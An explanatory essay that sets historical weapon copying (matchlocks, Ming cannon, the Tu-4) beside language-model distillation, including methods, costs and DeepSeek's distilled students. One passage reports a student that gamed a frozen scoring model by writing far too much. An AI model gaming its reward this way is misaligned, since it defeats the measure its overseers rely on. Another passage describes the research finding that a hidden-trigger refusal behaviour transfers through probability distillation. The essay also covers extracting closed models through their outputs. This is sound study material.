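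A closer copy took much longer. During and after the war, Korean workshops employed Chinese and Japanese experts, and new trades appeared, including locksmithing and screw-making. The Korean matchlock did not reach its mature form, with a forged barrel, a screwed plug and a brass snapping lock, until the end of the seventeenth century. Copying a gun's performance may therefore require far less help than reproducing the gun itself.

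### The Luzon guns and the cannon from shipwrecks

Ming officials adopted heavy European cannon only when they were losing a war. In 1619, the Manchus, a people from the northeast who would later conquer China, destroyed a large Ming army at Saerhu. The official Huang Kezuan responded by having founders cast heavy Spanish-style guns. *The Defeat in the Battle of Saerhu (1619)* (Huang, 2008) identifies the founders as craftsmen from southern Fujian who had gone to Spanish-ruled Manila to earn a living. *Notes and Queries* puts the number of guns at twenty-eight.

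These craftsmen had experience in a working foundry, which a captured gun cannot provide. But the guns had no great effect, and the Ming still lost the cities of Shenyang and Liaoyang to the Manchus in 1621. *Hong Yi Pao (紅夷砲) and Xi Yang Pao (西洋砲)* (2015), a post on the Ming weapons blog Great Ming Military, calls the guns terrible copies and explains that the Spanish had hired the men for low- and mid-skilled work, so they had never learned what a master founder knew.

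The explanation is plausible, since a workman who tends a furnace may never learn how the master sets the mould or chooses the thickness of the barrel. But there is little evidence that the guns were bad. Huang confirms where the men came from and that their guns did not bring victory, but an army can lose with good guns. *Notes and Queries* even supposes that the guns were formidable.

Shipwrecks provided better samples. *Import of Great Ordnance from European Shipwrecks in Late-Ming China* (Huang, 2004) reports that officials had forty-two large guns from three European wrecks taken to Beijing between 1621 and 1627. Most came from an English East India Company ship that sank off Guangdong on its way to Japan, according to Great Ming Military. An army can use a salvaged cannon without copying it, and some of these guns helped to hold the frontier city of Ningyuan in 1626.

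The Ming relied on skilled people as well as the wrecks. *Christian Convert Sun Yüan-Hua (1581-1632) and the Import of Western Cannons* (Huang, 1996) describes how the official Xu Guangqi and his fellow Christian converts brought both cannon and gunners from Portuguese Macao. In the 1640s, the court also hired the Jesuit Adam Schall to cast heavy guns in Beijing. Cossart adds that the government was especially keen to recruit Chinese craftsmen who had worked in the foundries of Macao and Manila. The Portuguese in Macao drew on Chinese skill too, hiring two Chinese masters in 1623 to make cast-iron guns.

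The best of the resulting guns improved on the originals. In *The Rise and Fall of Distinctive Composite-Metal Cannons* (2011), Huang dates the first Chinese copies of European muzzle-loading cannon to 1620 at the latest. In 1642, about two decades later, the Ming produced a gun with an iron inner barrel and a bronze outer one. It combined the advanced iron casting of southern China with a type of composite barrel that northern founders had invented more than a century earlier. It was lighter and cheaper than a bronze gun and could withstand more pressure.

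Bronze melts at a lower temperature than iron, so a founder can pour it around an iron tube without melting the tube. Bronze also shrinks more than iron as it cools, so it squeezes the tube and probably helps keep the tube from bursting. The Europeans supplied the gun's shape and proportions, but this part of its construction relied on skills the Chinese founders already had.

The Manchus were soon mass-producing similar guns, because Chinese craftsmen had joined their side. During the long peace that followed, Chinese gun founders forgot how to make them. When Britain attacked in 1840, officials revived the composite design and had founders cast guns of up to six tons, but the inner barrels were uneven and the metal was poor. Dozens of the old guns survive even now, so there were specimens to examine in 1840, but having them did not preserve the skill once nobody was practising it. The British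 guns of 1840 were also much better than those of the 1640s, so forgotten skill explains only some of China's defeat.

### Why a copied gun does not bring its use with it

An army that has copied a gun still has to decide what to do with it. Noordam argues from the writings of Ming officers and officials that it made sense for the Ming army to keep its old handgun, which earlier historians often took as a sign of conservatism. The handgun was a short barrel on a pole, and many soldiers carried a version with three barrels, the "three-eyed gun".

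When the arquebus arrived, China had used handguns for centuries, and its troops already knew how to fire them in volleys. The arquebus had longer range, was more accurate and pierced armour better, so the Ming used it for long-range shooting at chosen targets. It demanded more skill than the older handguns. European armies cared more about how fast their men could fire. In Europe, the arquebus largely replaced the bow, which takes years to master, and a recruit could learn to use the gun fairly quickly.

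The general Qi Jiguang, who admired the arquebus, found that having the gun was not enough when he took command on the northern frontier in the late 1560s. He complained that the soldiers there did not hold it level or against the cheek, ignored the sights, and lit the powder with a fuse in one hand instead of using the lock. They were firing an arquebus as though it were a handgun. Qi blamed stupidity and impatience, but cheap handguns sometimes burst, and a man who had learned on one had good reason to keep a gun away from his face. Noordam points out that men facing a cavalry charge also wanted to reload quickly.

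Qi settled for a mixture, with arquebuses for half of his gunners and handguns for the rest. Wang Minghe, an officer writing at the end of the century, defended such mixtures on practical grounds. In the north, the wind blew away the arquebus's priming powder and burning cord, and cold hands made it hard to load. A three-eyed gun was easier to use in these conditions, and a soldier could use it as a club once it was empty. It was also cheaper, at about 15 grams of silver against 26 for an arquebus in one campaign, although Noordam finds no official who gave this as a reason to keep it.

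The new way of fighting even disrupted how soldiers were paid. Ming soldiers earned rewards by bringing back the heads of enemies they had killed, but an arquebusier who shot someone at a distance could not leave the formation to collect the head. Several officials suggested that commanders keep a tally instead. Studying a captured gun would not have revealed this problem.

Noordam's sources are mostly manuals and proposals, which describe what officers wanted, not always what soldiers did. But orders for troops and weapons in the 1590s also mix the two types of gun, and a design for an infantry squad from the 1620s or 1630s has six men with three-eyed guns and only two with arquebuses. So a country's failure to adopt a foreign weapon widely is poor evidence that the country could not copy it.

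Heavy cannon were harder to use, and aiming them could involve tools and methods that were not part of the gun. In *Cannon and Wars in China in 1600-1900* (1996), Huang argues that Europeans were ahead in aiming guns as well as in making them. A gunner of the time could set the barrel's elevation by putting a quadrant, an angle-measuring tool with a plumb line, in the muzzle, and then use a table to convert the angle into a distance.

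*European Cannons and their impacts on Late-Ming Siege Warfare* studies rebels who had European-style cannon but not the tactics to go with them. In 1632 they besieged the city of Laizhou and seriously damaged its walls, but they failed to send in infantry quickly after the bombardment, which gave the defenders time to make repairs. The defenders, who learned faster, built a second wall and used sand and timber to absorb the shot, as European fortress builders had done in the previous century. Laizhou held out, but Chinese builders did not take up these ideas after the war.

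At sea, copying a gun was of little use without a suitable ship. A Chinese manual of the 1560s warned that a cannon firing a ball of about five pounds would rip open the war junk that carried it. Cossart describes the consequences in 1663, when the Manchu Qing dynasty fought a rival Chinese fleet of hundreds of junks, and fifteen Dutch ships with heavy guns turned the battle in the Qing's favour. Copying those guns for use afloat would have required new ship designs, new dockyards and newly trained crews, and Cossart thinks hiring the Dutch was often cheaper.

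### The Tu-4

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber was a much larger project than any of these. In 1944, three B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after running into trouble on raids against Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world, with pressurised cabins and remote-controlled gun turrets. The Soviets had nothing like it, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it.

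Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another to learn how it behaved and kept the third as a reference. They measured, weighed and photographed the parts, usually counted at about 105,000, and worked out what each was made of. Hundreds of factories and institutes then had to learn to make them. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than two years after the order. It entered service in 1949, and Soviet factories built roughly 850.

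Stalin wanted an exact copy, which made some sense for engineers who had never built such an aircraft. They could not tell which details mattered, so it was safest to keep them all, as a laser builder could have kept the short lead. Requiring an exact copy also settled arguments with suppliers, who could not replace a difficult part with one they already made.

Even so, the engineers could not make an exact copy. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimetres, so there was often no sheet of the right thickness. Using the next thickness up everywhere would have made the aircraft too heavy, and using the next one down might have made it too weak. The engineers had to recalculate the strength of the parts, choose a thickness for each and have the mills produce new sizes. The Tu-4 was at most a few per cent heavier than the original, though accounts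 differ on the exact figure.

The engineers also departed from the sample on purpose. They used a mostly Soviet engine, from a family that began with American engines made under licence in the 1930s, but based its turbochargers on the American ones. They replaced the B-29's machine guns with Soviet cannon. They also had to use Soviet equipment to identify the aircraft to friendly forces, because a copy of the American equipment would have identified the bomber as American.

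The Soviets built the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29, without any teaching from Boeing, which is strong evidence that samples can be enough even for a very complicated machine. But by 1945 the Soviet Union already had much of the skill and experience needed to learn from them. It had made tens of thousands of warplanes during the war. In the late 1930s, its engineers had also spent time at the Douglas factory in California to prepare for making the DC-3 airliner under licence, and they had already converted a set of American drawings from inches to millimetres.

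Copying the B-29 took the Soviets about two years, similar to the time Boeing had taken from the order for its first B-29s to the first flight. The samples let a less experienced industry keep to a similar timetable without making the same discoveries for itself. Copying also meant that the Soviets received a 1942 design in 1949, and within two years Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea.

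### Whether complexity has made copying harder

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the growing complexity of weapons has removed most of the advantage of being a latecomer. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that latecomers benefit because they can use the leaders' research without paying for it. The paper contrasts Germany before the First World War, which built battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought* within a few years, with today's China, which has had trouble building jet fighters to rival America's despite globalisation and cyber-espionage.

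They give two connected reasons. First, a more complex weapon requires more absorptive capacity, and more specialised capacity, because general industrial skills from civilian factories no longer transfer as easily as they did for battleships. Second, more of the knowledge needed to make the weapon is tacit and spread across large organisations. Kinbei could learn what he needed from one blacksmith, but no single engineer knows how to make a stealth fighter, so a copier cannot learn enough by hiring one.

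Complexity also leaves less room for small mistakes. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis describe how any of many subtle faults can ruin an aircraft's mission or make it unreliable. They call 5.9 defects per thousand lines of software a relatively small error rate. At that rate, a million-line program would contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter has several million lines. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they similarly argue that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

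Jet engines show why a sample helps less than it used to. The turbine blades of a modern jet engine work in gas hotter than their metal's melting point. They survive because they have internal cooling channels and protective coatings, and because each blade is a single crystal. A laboratory with a captured blade can identify the alloy and map the channels. But it cannot tell from the blade how fast the makers cooled the mould or how they kept faulty crystals from forming, and finding out may take years of trials. The copier faces the same problem as with the missing tap, but now lacks hundreds of tools and procedures.

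Software is different because a spy who steals a program has a perfect copy. But engineers wrote the program for particular sensors, engines and controls, so a copier whose aircraft has different ones must rewrite and retest much of it. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the Gillis told Gady (2019) that complexity had greatly reduced what a country gains from espionage and reverse engineering.

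The argument soon drew a reply in the same journal, Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019). Michael Horowitz had already offered a different account in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), in which the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use it. On that view, a weapon that is hard to build may still spread if it fits easily into the way a force already works. The Ming case supports him on the importance of organisation, since Qi Jiguang had good arquebuses but could not get his northern troops to use them properly.

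The two main cases in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* differ in industrial starting point as well as complexity. Germany in 1906 was a leading industrial country, with steelmakers and shipyards as good as almost any. China started much further behind and would have struggled to copy a demanding weapon of any period, so its slow progress might reflect its starting point rather than the complexity of modern weapons. However, China had foreign suppliers and opportunities for electronic theft that Germany lacked, and it still struggled with fighter engines for decades.

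Fighters are also not typical of all weapons. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014) credited the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing combined with access to foreign technology, some of it through espionage. It judged that Chinese research was not yet good enough to produce most modern weapons unaided, except missiles. A country with good missiles can threaten an opponent's airfields and ships even if its own fighters are worse.

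Chinese fighters have improved as well. The J-20, the stealth aircraft at the centre of the Gillis' comparison, first depended on Russian engines and now flies with Chinese ones, and China has built at least two hundred. The Gillis make a strong case that copying has become slower and more expensive, particularly for engines. Their case is much weaker as a claim that a determined and well-funded copier will stay behind, and it applies most directly to copiers who must rebuild the original's parts.

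## How one model is trained on another's outputs

A distiller starts with a model it already has (the student), often an open-weight base model from another company, and adjusts the student's weights until its answers are more like those of the original model (the teacher). It does not have to rebuild any part of the teacher. First it chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers and discards the poor ones. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining answers, and usually goes on to reinforcement learning.

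### Choosing prompts and filtering answers

The prompts determine which of the teacher's abilities the student can learn. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that copying one skill, such as mathematics or programming, takes far fewer queries than copying a teacher's general ability, which requires prompts on many subjects. A distiller with a limited budget does best to pick one or two valuable skills.

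Questions with checkable answers are especially useful because the distiller can tell which answers to keep. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them maths and programming problems, to train smaller Qwen and Llama models to reason like its own model R1. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this was authorised distillation, but an outsider would follow much the same steps. DeepSeek had its model answer each reasoning problem several times and kept only the correct answers. It checked some with a fixed rule, such as comparing a number with the known solution, and others by giving a second model the reference answer and asking it to judge. It also threw out reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or ran to long paragraphs.

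Filtering out wrong answers can make the training data more accurate than the teacher's usual output. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem one time in four. If the distiller collects eight independent answers to each problem, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The distiller can then train the student on correct solutions to most of these problems.

Outsiders soon used R1 in the same way. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several groups that paired maths or coding problems with R1 reasoning traces they had checked. Some projects are much smaller. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them,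 which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages for further training of a large Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

How much the student can learn from each answer depends on what the distiller can see. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then samples one. Distillation in the older, stricter sense uses all of these probabilities.

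Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked mostly with models that sort images or sounds into classes, but a language model chooses among tokens in the same way. The last layer of the network gives each option i a score zᵢ, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature softens the probabilities, bringing them closer together. Suppose a model is given a photograph of a BMW and scores "car" 5, "garbage truck" 2 and "carrot" 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4, they are about 57%, 27% and 16%.

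The label "car" tells a student model only the teacher model's top answer. The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which helps the student with pictures it has never seen. But a confident teacher gives wrong answers tiny probabilities. In one of Hinton and colleagues' examples, a handwritten 2 is given a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. The difference is useful information about the shape of that particular 2, but probabilities this small have almost no effect on training until a higher temperature softens the distribution and makes them larger.

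The student produces its own probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the student is from its target:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

### Learning from whole answers

A translation or an essay is a long series of such choices. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, who were shrinking translation models, first applied Hinton's method to each word in turn. But they wanted the student to match the teacher's preferences among whole sentences as well. If x is the original sentence and y a translation, the loss becomes:

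L = −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x)

Here the sum runs over every possible translation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty words, so nobody can compute it. Kim and Rush replaced the whole sum with one translation ŷ, the best that a search through the teacher's likeliest outputs could find. That leaves:

L ≈ −log q(ŷ | x)

The formula no longer includes the teacher's probabilities, and the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote. This worked well for Kim and Rush, whose best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. They admit that the method looks like a poor approximation. In their German–English tests, the chosen translation had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

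*SODA* (2026), a study of distillation from models such as GPT-5 and Claude, describes training a student model to reproduce the teacher's answers as the dominant way to learn from a closed model. The student is given a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then raises the probability of the token the teacher produced. The loss on that token is the negative natural log of its probability, so raising the probability from 2% to 50% reduces the loss from about 3.9 to 0.7. The program repeats this for each token of each answer, but not for the prompts, since the student does not need to learn to write questions.

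A student model trained on a teacher's text has to learn the teacher's phrasing, whether or not the phrasing matters. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which studies models that operate websites, separates a teacher's decisions, such as which button to click, from its style and tone. A small student has to use some of its limited capacity to imitate the style.

### Scoring the student's own text

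A student trained only on its teacher's text may do badly after its own first mistake, because the teacher's solutions contain few of the student's typical errors and so do not show it how to recover from them. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions in which a beginner gets stuck. The errors can also compound. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites an older result from imitation learning: if the student errs at a small rate ε on the teacher's text, the total harm over an answer of n tokens can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to εn², so doubling the answer's length could quadruple the harm.

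On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write and the teacher score. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, have the student answer a prompt and then compare its probabilities with the teacher's at every position in the student's own answer. A common measure of the difference is:

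D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. Training reduces its average over the student's answers.

Thinking Machines uses a simpler version that looks only at the token the student wrote:

penalty = log q(token) − log p(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is log 50, about 3.9. If the teacher gives it 60%, the penalty is slightly negative, which makes the student more likely to write that token again. In one example, a student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan with plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost none because it was predictable from the earlier tokens.

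The teacher is not always reliable when it works from text the student wrote. Song and Zheng report that when a teacher continues a student's unfinished mathematics solution, it gets fewer answers right as the student's part gets longer.

### What text-only access permits

Hinton's method needs the teacher's probabilities for every option, and Agarwal and colleagues' method needs them for text the student wrote. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* explains that matching all the probabilities also requires both models to divide text into tokens in the same way. The strongest closed models usually neither provide these probabilities nor use the same tokens as the student. A customer with text-only access can still train a student on the teacher's whole answers, or on its own attempts (on-policy) if something other than the teacher's probabilities scores them.

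In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to tell the student's answers from those of the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, and rewarded the student for answers that looked more like the teacher's. The second model has to keep learning along with the student, because when the researchers froze it, the student learned within about 300 steps to raise its score by writing far too much. Students trained the usual way, only on the teacher's answers, reused more of the teacher's short word sequences but received lower marks for quality.

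In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) score the student's answers against written criteria. For each problem, the teacher compares four of its own answers with eight of the student's and lists criteria that matter for this student, such as whether each step follows from the last. The teacher then checks each student answer against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. The method uses only text, but it requires a lot of extra work from the teacher, which an outsider would have to pay for.

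| Method | What the student trains on | What the distiller needs from the teacher | Possible with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching softened probabilities (Hinton and colleagues) | The teacher's probabilities | Probabilities for every option | No |
| Predicting whole answers (Kim and Rush) | The teacher's text | Text | Yes |
| On-policy, scored by probabilities (Agarwal and colleagues) | The student's own text | Probabilities for text the student wrote | No |
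| On-policy, scored by a second model or written criteria (Chi and colleagues; Hong and colleagues) | The student's own text | Text | Yes |

Text is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so a distiller could in principle recover them by asking the same question over and over. If a teacher has a 70% chance of answering "yes" and a 30% chance of answering "no", a hundred answers will usually be enough to estimate those chances to within about five or ten percentage points. But an option with a one-in-a-million chance would appear only about once in a million answers. Recovering the probabilities is even harder for long answers, because two answers to the same question soon diverge, and at most later points the distiller sees only one of the teacher's possible next words.

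The information lost by training on text instead of probabilities matters for some purposes but not others. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained small teachers on questions from a science test and then distilled them into students using unrelated prompts. The students' scores on the test rose by an average of 4.8 points, whether they learned from the teachers' text or from their probabilities. The researchers also trained other teachers to refuse any request containing a hidden trigger. Students that matched these teachers' probabilities refused 57.5% of such requests, while students trained on their text refused only about 1%. Behaviour that depends on a rare trigger seldom appears in ordinary text, which is probably why the students trained on text hardly learned it.

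In mathematics, Hong and colleagues even found that text worked better than probabilities. With the same teacher, student and problems, their method closed on average 74% of the gap between student and teacher on four competition tests, while scoring by probabilities closed 42%. One reason may be that a teacher's probabilities reward familiar wording as well as sound reasoning. When one student answer was correct and another was incorrect, the teacher's probabilities favoured the correct one only 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the written criteria. The test shows that a company cannot prevent on-policy distillation just by withholding probabilities. However, it used one small student and problems with definite answers, so it does not show that text is generally better.

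### Hidden reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes a trace z before it gives an answer y. In the notation of *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), the model f turns a prompt x into the pair (z, y), but the customer sees only y. With the full pair, the distiller can train the student on both parts of:

log q(z, y | x) = log q(z | x) + log q(y | x, z)

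The first part teaches the student to work on a problem x, and the second teaches it to turn that work z into an answer y. If the provider hides z, the distiller can only teach the student to produce y directly from x.

One training example in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how a final answer can leave out the doubts and checks in the reasoning trace before it. The problem reduces to finding a whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. In the trace, the model derives this formula, writes that it may be too simple, and rechecks its steps. It then factors 289, rules out one pair of factors, gets n = 12 from the other, and confirms that 12⁴ + 289 is 145². The final answer gives only a tidy derivation. A student model trained on this answer alone could learn the solution, but it would have no example of how to notice a possible mistake.

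The final answers still have some use. If they are correct, the distiller can use them as an answer key for the student's own attempts. Hiding the traces reduces what the student learns without preventing it from learning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) — 

a study of this defence — found that students trained on answers and short summaries alone did worse than students that also had fuller reasoning to learn from, but that some of the ability passed on even when the provider hid the traces.

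### The student's own reinforcement learning

After distillation, the developer usually continues with reinforcement learning on new problems. This works only if the student sometimes succeeds, because a model that always fails gets no signal about which attempts were better. Distillation can make the student good enough to solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning begins.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because each attempt provides so little information. The student may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score at the end, with no indication of where it went wrong. Thinking Machines argues that most of the computation goes into searching for a good strategy, and that copying a strategy takes much less. In one experiment, the company improved a model through reinforcement learning, then used the improved model to teach the original version. The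 student matched its teacher in seven to ten times fewer training steps. The company had access to the teacher's probabilities, so an outsider with only the teacher's text should not expect the same saving.

A developer can also combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Agarwal and colleagues train the student with both a reward for good results and a penalty for departing from the teacher, with an adjustable weight on each. How much reinforcement learning a student needs after distillation depends on the skill, and complex tasks may require a lot.

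### What the tokens cost

Epoch AI estimates that the R1 distillation used about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek's own figures give 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion. (Epoch AI describes this distillation as using probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on text.) Suppose an outsider had to buy 4 billion tokens through an API at $15 per million, an assumed price:

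4,000 million tokens × $15 per million = $60,000

Prices differ between models and change often, but the total cost is proportional to the price. At $5 per million tokens it would be $20,000, and at $50 it would be $200,000.

Epoch AI also estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, based on Anthropic's allegation of at least 10 million exchanges and a guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange. At the same assumed price, those tokens would cost $1.5 million.

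These sums leave out the answers the distiller throws away. If it keeps one answer in four, the $60,000 becomes $240,000. Most of the tokens in a reasoning example are probably in the trace, so a distiller that pays for hidden reasoning gets much less training material for its money.

Training the student on the finished examples can cost less than $1,000. Thinking Machines estimates that training a model with 8 billion weights on 400,000 examples takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. A recent AI chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 260 hours, at $2 to $3 an hour. Reinforcement learning costs more. Alibaba's Qwen team reported using 17,920 chip-hours for a model of the same size, which would cost roughly $36,000 to $54,000 at those rates. Larger students cost more at both stages.

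The larger expenses are harder to estimate. The distiller needs engineers who can prepare the data and notice when training goes wrong, and it will probably have many failed runs before a good one. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, use much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs. The distiller also needs a base model. It may be able to download one for free, but only because another company has paid to train it.

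### The sealed gun

If the traders on Tanegashima had locked an arquebus in an iron box with only the muzzle showing, the smiths could have asked an attendant to load it with any charge, aim it anywhere and fire it as often as they liked, but they could never have opened the box. After ten thousand shots, they would have had an excellent table of ranges and could have predicted where the next ball would land. But the table could not fire a ball, and although the smiths would have known how well their own gun had to shoot, they would have learned very little about how to make one.

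A distiller is in much the same position as these smiths, yet can end up with a working student model. One reason is that a program that perfectly predicted a language model's answers could do the model's job, since the customer wants only the answers, whereas a perfect prediction of a gun's shots is not a gun. Hinton and colleagues similarly suggest regarding a model's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" rather than identifying it with the model's particular weights. A model with quite different weights could also learn that mapping.

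The other reason is that the distiller has an automatic way of finding suitable weights. The smiths would have the same advantage if they had an unfinished gun whose shape depended on millions of tiny screws, and a machine that compared that gun's shots with the sealed gun's. After each comparison, the machine would work out which way to turn every screw to make the shots match more closely. The smiths could then get a good gun without understanding it, and its breech might look nothing like the sealed gun's.

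For a neural network, calculus does the work of this machine. If θ stands for all the student's weights and L for the loss, each training step is:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) measures how a small change in each weight affects the loss, and η sets the step size. Calculating the gradient requires the student's weights and the teacher's outputs, but not the teacher's weights.

A student trained this way might only memorise the answers it has seen, just as a gun adjusted at one range might miss at others. Hinton and colleagues tested something similar with handwritten digits by removing every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what makes a shape look like a 3 from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. Text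 carries less of this information, so a student trained on text has to rely more on its earlier training.

Distillation depends heavily on a capable base model. Agarwal and colleagues start with students that can already write adequate answers, because a teacher's corrections are of little use when the student writes gibberish. Qwen2.5 models learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens, but Alibaba had already trained those models on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 4,000 times as many. A distiller that started from random weights would need another source for the knowledge gained in that earlier training. Buying 18 trillion tokens from a teacher at $15 per million would cost $270 million, although well-chosen text might reduce the number needed.

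## How much of the teacher's ability reaches the student

The answer depends on the measure. The simplest one divides the student's score on a test by the teacher's. If the teacher gets 80% and the student 60%, the student has three quarters of the teacher's score. But the student may have scored 50% before it saw a single answer from the teacher. Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rec-Distill*, allow for this by measuring how much of the teacher's lead the student takes over:

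η = (student after distillation − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In the example, η is (60 − 50) / (80 − 50), or one third. Ding and colleagues at the Chinese company ByteDance reached just over 60% at best. Their models predict how people will respond to recommended items and advertisements, so the figure is a poor guide to language models, but the formula applies to any test.

A company short of chips may care more about how much compute distillation saves. It can measure this by estimating the compute a model would need to reach the student's score without a teacher, then dividing that by the compute used to train the student. The result depends heavily on whether the second figure includes the compute used to train the teacher, which an outsider doesn't have to supply.

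Neither measure shows how the student compares with its teacher across subjects. A student may match its teacher in competition mathematics but know far less about chemistry, and a single test will not show this difference.

### DeepSeek's six students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, but their scores are unusually good evidence because DeepSeek published results for the teacher and its students on the same tests.

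DeepSeek did not train these students with reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, doing so could have improved them substantially, but the aim was to show the effect of distillation alone. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 hard problems a year, and MATH is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier. GPQA has 198 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

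| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion weights | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
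| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (no distillation from R1) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 7.2 points below R1 on AIME, a difference of about two problems out of thirty, and 9.4 points below it on GPQA. These gaps are 9% of R1's score on AIME and 13% on GPQA. A likely reason for the larger gap on GPQA is that AIME mostly tests careful working with school mathematics, while GPQA also tests specialised facts, which a smaller model has less room to store.

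The smallest student also fits the pattern once GPQA scores are adjusted for guessing. It had 36% of R1's score on AIME and 47% on GPQA, but each GPQA question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Counting only the points above that level, the student had 19% of R1's GPQA score.

*DeepSeek-R1* calls it remarkable that such a small model could beat the best closed models. The small model did so only in mathematics, and only against models that had not learned to reason at length. It scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME but far lower on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, so its mathematics scores alone would give a very misleading picture of its abilities.

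The larger students also save less computation than their number of weights suggests. R1 has 671 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the 32-billion-weight student, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, while the student uses all of its weights. The student therefore takes up far less memory than R1 but needs almost as much computation per token. The smaller students need much less computation, but they lost much more of the teacher's ability.

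Some of that loss is in reliability, which extra computation can partly restore. The 7-billion-parameter student could often find the right answer to AIME problems, but not consistently. When DeepSeek had it answer each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, higher than R1's score with one attempt. The same method raised R1's score to 86.7%.

The base model mattered too. The Llama student with 70 billion weights was more than twice the size of the largest Qwen student, yet did slightly worse on AIME and about the same on MATH and LiveCodeBench. All six students learned from the same teacher, so at least part of the difference must come from how the base models differed before distillation.

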